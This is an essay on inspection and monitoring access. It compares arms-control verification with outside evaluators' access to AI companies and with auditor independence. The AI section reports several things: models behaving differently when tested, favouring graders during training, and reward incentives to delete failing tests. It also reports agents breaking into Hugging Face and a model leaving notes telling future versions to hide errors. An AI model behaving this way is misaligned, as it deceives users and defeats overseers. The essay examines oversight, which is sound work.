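Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, allows for this by supposing that the other side is one of three types: one that will violate regardless, one that will comply regardless, and one that complies only if it fears detection. Better detection changes only the third type's conduct. This is the selection problem again, since a party that complies under inspection might have complied without it.

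The party may also be several people with different incentives, who may not calculate carefully. A quarry foreman who earns a bonus for late deliveries gets part of the gain from a breach, while the company pays the fine, so a fine large enough to deter the owners may not deter him. A lack of careful calculation matters less. Kolokoltsov and colleagues model people who copy others who seem to be doing better. Breaches then spread while they bring a net gain on average and decline when they don't, so the same threshold applies, though conduct takes time to adjust.

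Repeated checks raise the chance of detection only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Ten independent visits, each with a 20% chance of catching a continuing breach, have an 89% chance of catching it at least once. But if the quarry does its late blasting in a pit that no inspector knows about, ten visits are no better than one. Random sampling has the same weakness, because a sample can include only items on the list it is drawn from. Sampling Syria's declared stockpile, however often, would not have found the munitions that Assad had left out of the declaration.

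Finally, the penalty has to hurt the party more than it hurts whoever imposes it, or *r* will probably be low. Arms control findings have often brought little or no penalty, and the council has to consider the jobs at the quarry. If it would suspend the licence after only one finding in ten, even certain detection would deter the quarry only if its loss were at least nine times its gain. A longer suspension would increase the loss, but it would also put more of the town out of work, which may make the council less willing to order it.

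## Access for arms inspectors

Inspectors' chance of detecting a breach depends first on where they may go. A state can watch another by satellite, visit sites the other has declared, including on short notice, keep a team outside a factory gate, or demand to see a place it suspects.

### Watching from outside

Satellites, radars and listening posts can be used without anyone's permission, and they are good at finding things that are large and slow to build. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, describe the best-known case. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required large early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the edge. Because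 the location itself broke the treaty, nobody had to inspect the inside of the radar to establish the violation. The Soviet Union claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, but eventually admitted the violation.

Satellites cannot see through roofs or count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. They were also poor at monitoring Soviet missile factories because, as Woolf explains, they could not watch all the time, and at a busy plant it was hard to tell which vehicles carried missiles limited by a treaty.

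A treaty can make this kind of watching easier. During the INF Treaty's first three years, up to six times a year, either side could ask the other to open the roofs of the launcher shelters at a base for long-range mobile missiles. The host had six hours to roll the missiles into the open and had to leave them there until 12 hours after the request.

### Visits to declared sites

Inspectors make routine visits to check what a state has declared. Under the INF Treaty, each side could visit every base and support site the other had listed, except missile factories, and count what was there between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect. Inspectors on such a visit can find that a base holds 40 missiles when the list gives 36, but they can't detect four missiles hidden in a forest. The visits still make cheating harder, because a state that wants extra missiles has to build and supply a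 secret base for them.

A host that knows the date of an inspection can also remove evidence beforehand, so the treaty added short-notice inspections. The inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team would land at an entry point such as Moscow, and the team named the site it would inspect only after arriving. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, the host then had one hour to stop any missile or launcher covered by the treaty from leaving the site, and nine hours to take the team there. Up to ten inspectors had 24 hours to search every building, vehicle and container big enough to hold a banned missile or its equipment, and they could post colleagues at the exits.

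Each side could make 20 of these visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then ten a year for five, for a total of 185. The visits covered only sites that were or had been on the list. They ended in 2001, although the ban on the missiles was permanent. The United States first accused Russia of breaking the treaty in 2013–14, over a new ground-launched cruise missile. By then, American inspectors had had no right of entry for more than a decade. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

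### New START's inspections, and their end

New START allowed each side 18 short-notice visits a year, down from 28 under its predecessor, START. Ten were "Type One" visits to bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. The other eight, "Type Two", were to places such as storage sites, repair shops and test ranges, where inspectors could count weapons that were not deployed or confirm that old ones had been destroyed. These totals overstate the cut, because a Type One visit combined two checks that START had counted separately, and because Russia had fewer sites open to inspection, which Woolf puts at about 34, down from 60. New START set the warning before a team landed at 32 hours, longer than under the INF Treaty.

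On a Type One visit to a missile or submarine base, inspectors chose one missile, counted its warheads, and compared the count with the number declared for that missile. The host could hide the warheads under individual covers. The count could expose an overloaded missile, but ten missiles a year is a small sample. Suppose a side had 300 missiles and secretly added warheads to 30 of them. If every missile were equally likely to be chosen, a year's visits would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the 30. If only three were overloaded, the chance would be about 10%. Inspectors also read the missiles' serial numbers, which could expose an undeclared missile placed among the declared ones. Critics objected that Russia supplied the numbers, so the United States could not confirm that each was unique.

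The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before stopping in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Each side was allowed 18 a year, or about 324 in total over the first nine years, so both used their rights almost fully. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine, while promising to respect the limits on numbers. Neither side could therefore check warhead counts on site for almost six of the treaty's 15 years. The treaty expired in February 2026, ending its inspection rights and its ban on interfering with the other side's satellites.

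### A permanent presence at the gate

American inspectors lived outside the gate of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk because occasional visits would not have been enough. The plant assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the INF Treaty allowed, but one of its stages looked from outside like part of a banned missile. Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made motors for the banned Pershing missile. The Moscow Times (2012) describes a 13-year mission.

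The inspection protocol, in the copy published by the Federation of American Scientists, required any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile to leave the site through one gate, with one road and one railway line. Up to 30 inspectors could weigh and measure these vehicles and take images through the walls of a missile's canister. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened and look inside.

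Inspectors at a factory gate can detect banned missiles leaving that factory and count the permitted ones, which is why START kept the arrangement. They cannot detect missiles built at another factory or before they arrived. The earlier missiles mattered because the United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had already made.

American inspectors left the Votkinsk missile factory in December 2009. Instead of inspectors at the factory, New START required 48 hours' notice before a missile left a factory. By then Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, and one inspector recalled going months without inspecting any. Ending the inspectors' presence was probably a reasonable saving, but it replaced an independent count with Russia's own statements.

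### Looking beyond the list

All these visits start from a list written by the inspected state, a weakness that ordinary IAEA safeguards shared. Inspectors checked declared nuclear material, mostly at agreed points inside declared plants, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected nuclear work until 1991. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement now in force in about 140 states.

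A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, research on making nuclear fuel, and workshops that build parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another visit. They can wipe surfaces to collect particles of uranium or plutonium, which may show that somebody has enriched uranium in a building the state called a warehouse. Ordinary inspections mainly test whether the declaration is correct, while the protocol also helps the agency judge whether the declaration is complete.

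Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, inspectors may take only environmental samples away from declared places, and a state that cannot admit them there may offer a neighbouring location or other evidence instead. States can also decline the protocol or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021.

### Challenge inspection and who can stop it

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the broadest access. Any member that suspects a breach can request a "challenge inspection" at any place it chooses on another member's territory. The accused state has no veto, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member executive council (31 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it.

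Access can be slow. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team lands and can then take up to 108 hours to let it inside the site, a total of five days. That is enough time to move a lorryload of shells, despite two safeguards. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and traces of a chemical agent are hard to remove.

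The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would require a vote to approve an inspection. A worldwide network of sensors already detects suspicious tremors, and an inspection would try to establish whether one was a nuclear explosion. At least 30 of the executive council's 51 members would have to approve it, so 22 members could block it by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 members openly vote against it.

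A low chance that an inspection will be approved weakens deterrence, just as a low chance of punishment does. Delay also matters, because the inspectors would have up to six days from the request to reach the country, and the amount of xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can leak from an underground nuclear test, halves about every five days.

### Deterrent or dead right?

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and at least the end of 2024. The threat of an inspection may deter violations so well that no member has needed to request one. A state planning a secret weapons plant has to consider that inspectors could arrive within days, and the OPCW rehearses challenge inspections so that it is ready to carry them out. Alternatively, the right to request an inspection may have lapsed in practice because members no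 longer expect anyone to use it.

The two readings predict different things. If the right to a challenge inspection deterred breaches, there should be few serious suspicions, but there have been several. Britain blamed Russia for the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, and asked the OPCW to identify the substance in Britain without requesting a search in Russia. In 2021, after the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 45 members sent Russia written questions. The OPCW's staff doubted Syria's declaration for years, but members relied on fact-finding missions and further questions. Syria had hidden munitions all along, so the right neither deterred it nor helped to find them.

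Members have understandable reasons not to request an inspection. One that finds nothing comes close to acquitting the accused state, the request may reveal an intelligence source, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. Syria was also an extreme case, a country at war that joined the convention under threat of attack. The right to request an inspection may still discourage a more cautious government from building a secret plant, and nobody would know that it had. But the record fits a right with almost no practical force much better than it fits successful deterrence.

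The contrast with New START suggests why years can pass without a challenge inspection. New START inspectors had an annual quota, so a visit implied no accusation and an unused visit was wasted. A challenge inspection begins with an accusation, and each year without one makes the next request look more hostile. The earlier START treaty avoided this by counting visits to a few listed "suspect sites" toward the same annual quota as ordinary data checks.

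### When access is dangerous

A state may refuse inspectors even when it has no breach to hide, because inspections could reveal other secrets to a rival. These may include the locations of sites the rival could attack.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, make this the main explanation for the shortage of arms agreements. In their model, one state might secretly arm, and another watches it. Let *λ* be the chance that a period of secret effort succeeds, *τ* the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded, *k* the cost of the effort, and *G* what the new weapons would be worth compared with being caught and punished. A deal also creates a surplus, *S*, by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. Leaving out the discount for delay, the first state can be induced to comply if

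[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the largest reward the other state could offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. With *S* = 2, *G* = 12, *k* = 0.2 and *λ* = 0.1, monitoring must catch at least 44% of efforts. If *λ* rises to 0.15 and nothing else changes, it must catch 76%. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

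Coe and Vaynman's transparency requirement sets a minimum for access, and their security requirement sets a maximum. Beyond that maximum, the watching state would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement with inspections is possible. Without the security requirement, the two states could always find a level of inspection that supported a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

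Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence is strongest for the years between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could watch, but failed to limit armies and air forces, because that would have required inspectors. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and the First Lord spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Coe and Vaynman argue that in Iraq, the sites inspectors most needed to see were also those that protected Saddam Hussein's life.

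During the INF talks in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. It later concluded that it could not accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth technology and radar. The final treaty opened far fewer places to inspection. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under these rules, but judged that they would still learn enough.

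### The reply from managed access

That compromise is an example of managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the commitment. Inspectors learn whether the host is complying and as little else as possible. At Votkinsk, equipment could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing the permitted missile's design. On short-notice INF visits, only the host could operate the cameras, and inspectors could not look inside anything too small to hold a banned item. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to testing for particular banned substances.

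In Coe and Vaynman's terms, managed access raises the maximum amount of monitoring a state can accept, because each gain in detection reveals less of what the state needs to keep secret. It works best when a breach has a simple physical sign, such as a length, a weight or a chemical. It works much less well when inspectors can't get the evidence without learning the secret, for example when they need to question the leader's bodyguards. An independent monitor that reports only whether the state is complying could in principle help even then, but the inspected state has to believe that its enemies have not recruited the monitor's staff.

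Claims that inspection is dangerous can also be excuses. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders came to think their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A monitor can test such a claim by offering covers, cruder instruments or a different team. It is more suspicious for a host to reject every alternative than to reject only the first, though this is not proof.

Political relations may matter more than the design of inspections. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before it is useful to work out how to verify it without exposing either side to espionage. Podvig and Woolf add that, according to most experts, American–Soviet relations improved before the two sides changed their approach to negotiations. This weakens the argument that better inspection rules made the INF Treaty possible.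 But the two explanations overlap, since a government that fears war less also loses less by letting inspectors in.

### Grading access

Five questions help to compare one right of access with another:

- **Where** may inspectors go, and who wrote the list of places?
- **When** may they go, and does the right end before the commitment does?
- **How soon** do they arrive, compared with the time it takes to hide a breach?
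- **What may they measure**, and would it distinguish a breach from permitted conduct?
- **Who can refuse**, and what does refusing cost them?

| Right of access | Where | When | How soon | What inspectors may measure | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF short-notice visit | Listed and formerly listed sites, except factories | Yearly quota, 1988–2001 | Nine hours after naming the site | Size, weight, radiation | Nobody, under the rules |
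| New START Type One visit | Listed bases | Ten a year; none after March 2020 | At least 32 hours' warning before landing | Weapons at the base, and warheads on one missile | Nobody, under the rules; Russia did in 2022 |
| Additional Protocol | Declared places; elsewhere for sampling only | When the agency has a reason to look | 24 hours, or two if already on site | Traces of nuclear material, radiation | The state, away from declared places, if it offers an alternative |
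| Chemical challenge inspection | Anywhere in a member state | When a member requests it | Up to five days from warning to entry | Whatever managed access leaves open | 31 of 41 council members |
| Test-ban inspection | An area of up to 1,000 square kilometres | Only once the treaty is in force | Up to six days from the request | Aftershocks, radioactive gas and particles | Any 22 of 51 council members |

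The last column records legal rights, but a state willing to accept the political consequences can refuse inspectors under any of these rules. In 1993, the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea that the country had not declared as nuclear. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments learned from this that North Korea would rather leave the treaty than let inspectors look, but they did not learn what was in the buildings.

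## Access for outside evaluators of AI companies

Unlike an arms inspector, who has to get into a missile base, an outside evaluator of an AI company mostly needs to use its computers and question its staff. No treaty gives outsiders a right to do either, so the companies largely set the terms. Until recently, they often let evaluators only query a model shortly before its release. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders access like an employee's, and by mid-November both had made agreements with evaluators who would work inside the companies.

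### What each kind of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024), an influential case for wider access, distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send a model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internal workings, including its weights, and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers material around the model, such as training data, code and the results of the company's own tests. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that questioning a model can reveal a fault but is a poor way to explain it or to show that there are no others.

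Outside evaluators can miss rare faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. An evaluator who holds 10,000 test conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, yet a model that holds ten million conversations a day would do it about a hundred times a day. More testing helps only if the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers. That work showed that models may act differently when they know somebody is testing them.

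An evaluator who can see a model's internal workings can look for signs that it recognises a test, suppress those signs, and see whether its behaviour changes. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that a company saves during training, can show when a behaviour appeared. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model receives rewards for its answers. During this phase, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what users had asked for, a trend that an evaluator with only the last checkpoint could not have seen.

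Training data and code show what behavior the company rewarded in its model. If the program that scores the model's work gives full marks when the model deletes a failed test, an evaluator who reads the program can find the incentive to cheat before anyone catches the model cheating.

Monitoring logs show what models did during training and in the company's own use. There is usually far too much to read, so evaluators take samples or have other AI models read the logs. An evaluator who reads 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no sabotage can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contain any. In a training run with ten million transcripts, up to about 10,000 could still contain sabotage. The logs also contain only what the company's monitoring system recorded, so the evaluator needs to know what the system misses.

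Internal messages and interviews mainly provide evidence about the company. Messages can show that a team knew about a fault before release, or that staff routinely skip a check that the written policy requires. Interviews help an evaluator decide where to look. Employees "help you find your blind spots", says Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. But employees may keep quiet if their employer chooses who is interviewed or hears what they said.

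### Why testing the finished model misses so much

Companies often use a model internally long before they release it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model could work against its developer during that time, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on company procedures that no test of the model alone can reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the company runs the model and how the company responds to an alarm.

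In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument rests on the order of events. In another example, according to UA.News, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users.

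Testing the released model is still the right way to check some commitments, such as a company's promise that the public cannot get instructions for a nerve agent from it. Checking a promise about how the company trains its models, or what it lets them do internally, requires other evidence.

Companies have gradually widened access since 2023. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. The reviewers still had to assume that Anthropic had answered many of their questions in good faith. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies provided their most capable internal models, the raw reasoning those models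 write before they answer, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

That summer OpenAI also tried giving outside evaluators access on its own premises. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff between 21 July and 11 August. They had an escort on site, and the devices OpenAI issued them never left the premises.

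### From the September pledges to the autumn terms

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explained that such access would let evaluators watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic conceded that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see.

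"Employee-like" access doesn't specify which employee, and a receptionist and a head of security can open very different files. METR suggested a better comparison in October, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It said evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as "an employee studying similar questions".

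Anthropic moved first, announcing employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) set out the main terms. Only METR has the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. In September, Anthropic had presented its partnership with Accenture as a step towards embedding evaluators, but in October Accenture had more limited access than METR.

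On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations (much of the announcement is quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo is to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and the two have provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce is to look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may make the models safer, but it is hard to call it verification.

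| Arrangement | Team and duration | What is open | What is closed or restricted | Talking to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people; CNA gives no end date | Company computers, office space, and internal systems roughly on a par with those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Staff may share what they would tell a colleague working on alignment risk, outside the closed categories |
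| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Relevant code and data, training transcripts with rewards, selected models and checkpoints, monitoring systems | Anything beyond the agreed claims, models and periods; anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo may propose others |
| OpenAI and METR | Unclear | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Other training runs, in the first phase | Unclear |
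| OpenAI and Transluce | Unclear | Models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved | Models and documents it has not approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | Unclear |

### Whether OpenAI's terms fall short

Critics immediately compared these terms with Altman's promise. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff message one another. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI had dismissed him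 and two other safety staff, so he may hold a grudge, but he also knew the earlier arrangements first-hand.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to staff not yet on the approved list and can ask the company for formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

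OpenAI is right that standards are missing, but Altman himself compared the access to an employee's, and on any ordinary reading the terms fall short of that. An employee studying alignment could talk to a colleague without asking permission. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to belittle its own work, said at the start that its access was not comparable to an employee's, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. The programme plausibly satisfies the Accord's text, which calls only for an independent external assessment and does not specify its depth.

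However, a company that limits access is not always avoiding scrutiny. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building evaluations around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify. Six people could spend four months searching a large company's files without settling anything, but with a precise claim to test, they would know which records to request. Limited access becomes a problem when it covers less than the claim does.

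Apollo's task at OpenAI shows how this can happen. It is to test four claims, each of which needs different evidence:

- **Training did not reward subversion**, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the developer's controls. Testing this takes training data, rewards and transcripts.
- **Strong tests do not bring subversion out.** Apollo needs the models themselves, and enough computing power to test them hard.
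- **Models have not attempted it during internal use.** The evidence is in logs of that use, together with a map of what the logs leave out.
- **Somebody could detect the reasoning behind it.** Apollo has to see both the models' raw reasoning and the monitoring that reads it.

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI was not giving the access it had committed to. According to Infobae, he wrote that the company had treated part of one model's training as the whole scope of the evaluation. If so, Apollo can examine the first claim for that training but can hardly examine the third, because training records do not show what models did once staff were using them.

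Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that the access was only initial and that Meinke had misrepresented it. He said that the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and to staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. The November announcement partly supports him, since it describes a first stage of access and implies a second. But with only four months in all, late access may be of little use. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

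The first phase of METR's assessment at OpenAI is similarly limited. It covers only the largest training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed covering more. Finding no problems in that run would be weak evidence about other runs.

### The same questions put to Anthropic

Anthropic's terms are closer to the September pledge. Anthropic makes clear which kind of employee it has in mind by comparing the access to that of its own risk assessment teams. Its staff do not need to be on an approved list to talk to METR, but the terms only permit them to talk and do not oblige them to. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. CNA's account of the terms does not mention whether Anthropic agreed to such interviews.

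The exclusion of model architecture may matter more than it seems. Training code normally reveals the architecture, so the exclusion probably keeps evaluators from seeing some of the code that METR wanted them to see. Evaluators who do not know how a model works may also find it harder to judge whether its real reasoning happens in the reasoning it writes out. Anthropic has a commercial reason to guard these details, but a person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings told Reuters that information companies treat as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing a model's risks.

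Six people is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of established practice. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. OpenAI faces the same objection. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered less reliable than people.

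Some of the apparent difference between the two companies may reflect who has described the evaluators' access so far. Most of what is known about METR's terms at Anthropic comes from Anthropic, while Apollo has described the restrictions it faced in detail and complained about them publicly.

### Reports still to come

As of 23 November, METR's list of publications has no report from either autumn arrangement. It does include a review of Anthropic, dated 5 November, which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said was separate from the embedded evaluations. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR used about 11 weeks of internal data, interviewed employees, and compared the public and private versions of a company risk report. METR concluded that the public version understated how much development had sped up. The review shows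 that internal data and interviews can expose a misleading public account, but it doesn't show how much employee-like access would add.

Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. It has not said when its four months begin. Even if they began on the day of the announcement, they would run until mid-March 2027. Apollo says both reports will list the questions it could not assess. Those lists should show more clearly than the present argument whether OpenAI gave it enough access.

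## Who chooses, pays and edits the monitor

An evaluator who can read every file may still write a misleading report if the company he is checking chose him, pays him and edits his text. People who worry about this tend to ask whether the evaluator is independent, meaning he has no stake in the result. They also need to ask whether he is credible, meaning others have reason to believe the result.

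A monitor can have either quality without the other. The neighbour with the microphone is not independent, because she wants the quarry to be quieter. But if anyone can read her log and set up a second microphone, the town has good reason to believe her. Suppose a retired surveyor from another county visits the quarry once, keeps no notes and tells the council that all is well. He has no stake in the answer, but the council has little reason to rely on him. Arms control treaties between rivals mostly use monitors like the neighbour, who have a stake in the result but whose work others can check. American inspectors under New START worked for Russia's chief adversary, but they counted warheads in front of Russian escorts, who could dispute a wrong count on the spot.

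Independence therefore matters most when nobody else can repeat the check.

### When the polluter hires the auditor

The best evidence on this comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to get an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. A team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the air, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. The court had tried to keep auditors honest by requiring teams to have technical qualifications and get a new certificate every two years, and by barring firms from auditing the same plant more than three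 years in a row. An auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Some said a plant could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200–300). Among plants under the ordinary system that disclosed what they paid, the average was 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

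The sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for this kind of audit. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a modest profit.
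- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks and at the same points in the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers needed measurements from both groups to find out what plants really emitted, so towards the end of the second year the colleges also made unannounced repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors of those plants did not know this could happen. The researchers compared the repeat measurements with the auditors' own readings to see how often auditors misreported. About six months after the last audits, they ran a separate pollution survey, which collected 2,953 samples from 408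 plants across the two groups.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Many of these were just below the limit, perhaps because very low readings would have looked odd. Under the new rules, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report compliance falsely, a fall of about 80%. The difference held within firms that audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time, so the new rules changed how auditors behaved and did not just replace dishonest auditors with honest ones.

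Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary), mostly at the dirtiest plants. These plants risked the most from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit. Truthful auditing would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never punished anybody.

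The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Separating their effects would have required more groups, such as one with assigned auditors but no repeat checks. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when somebody repeats the readings. A plant can bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeats the readings, and even an honest auditor will struggle to do the work if the fee doesn't cover the laboratory's bill.

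Higher pay alone seems unlikely to explain the improvement. Doing the job properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the measurements, but the average fee rose by only 21,000, so many auditors could have made more money by keeping the increase and still inventing the numbers. Duflo and colleagues also have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus further improved reporting in the second year. None of this shows whether random assignment of auditors would have worked without repeat checks, or repeat checks without random assignment, which a regulator who could afford only one would need to know.

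### Inspectors who depend on governments

In Gujarat, the party being checked put pressure on the monitor. International inspectors also face pressure from governments that suspect the party being inspected.

The IAEA's member states pay for it, and the United States contributes about a quarter of the regular budget. An inspected state cannot replace the agency with a more lenient one, but it can reject individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

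The agency also has no spies, so it depends partly on governments for leads about undeclared sites. A government that supplies a lead usually hopes for a particular finding, and it may forbid the agency to share the evidence with the accused state. When the agency questioned Iran about documents describing nuclear weapons research, Iran called them forgeries and complained that it could not have copies of some. Withholding evidence may be necessary to protect a source, but it makes the finding harder for anyone else to check.

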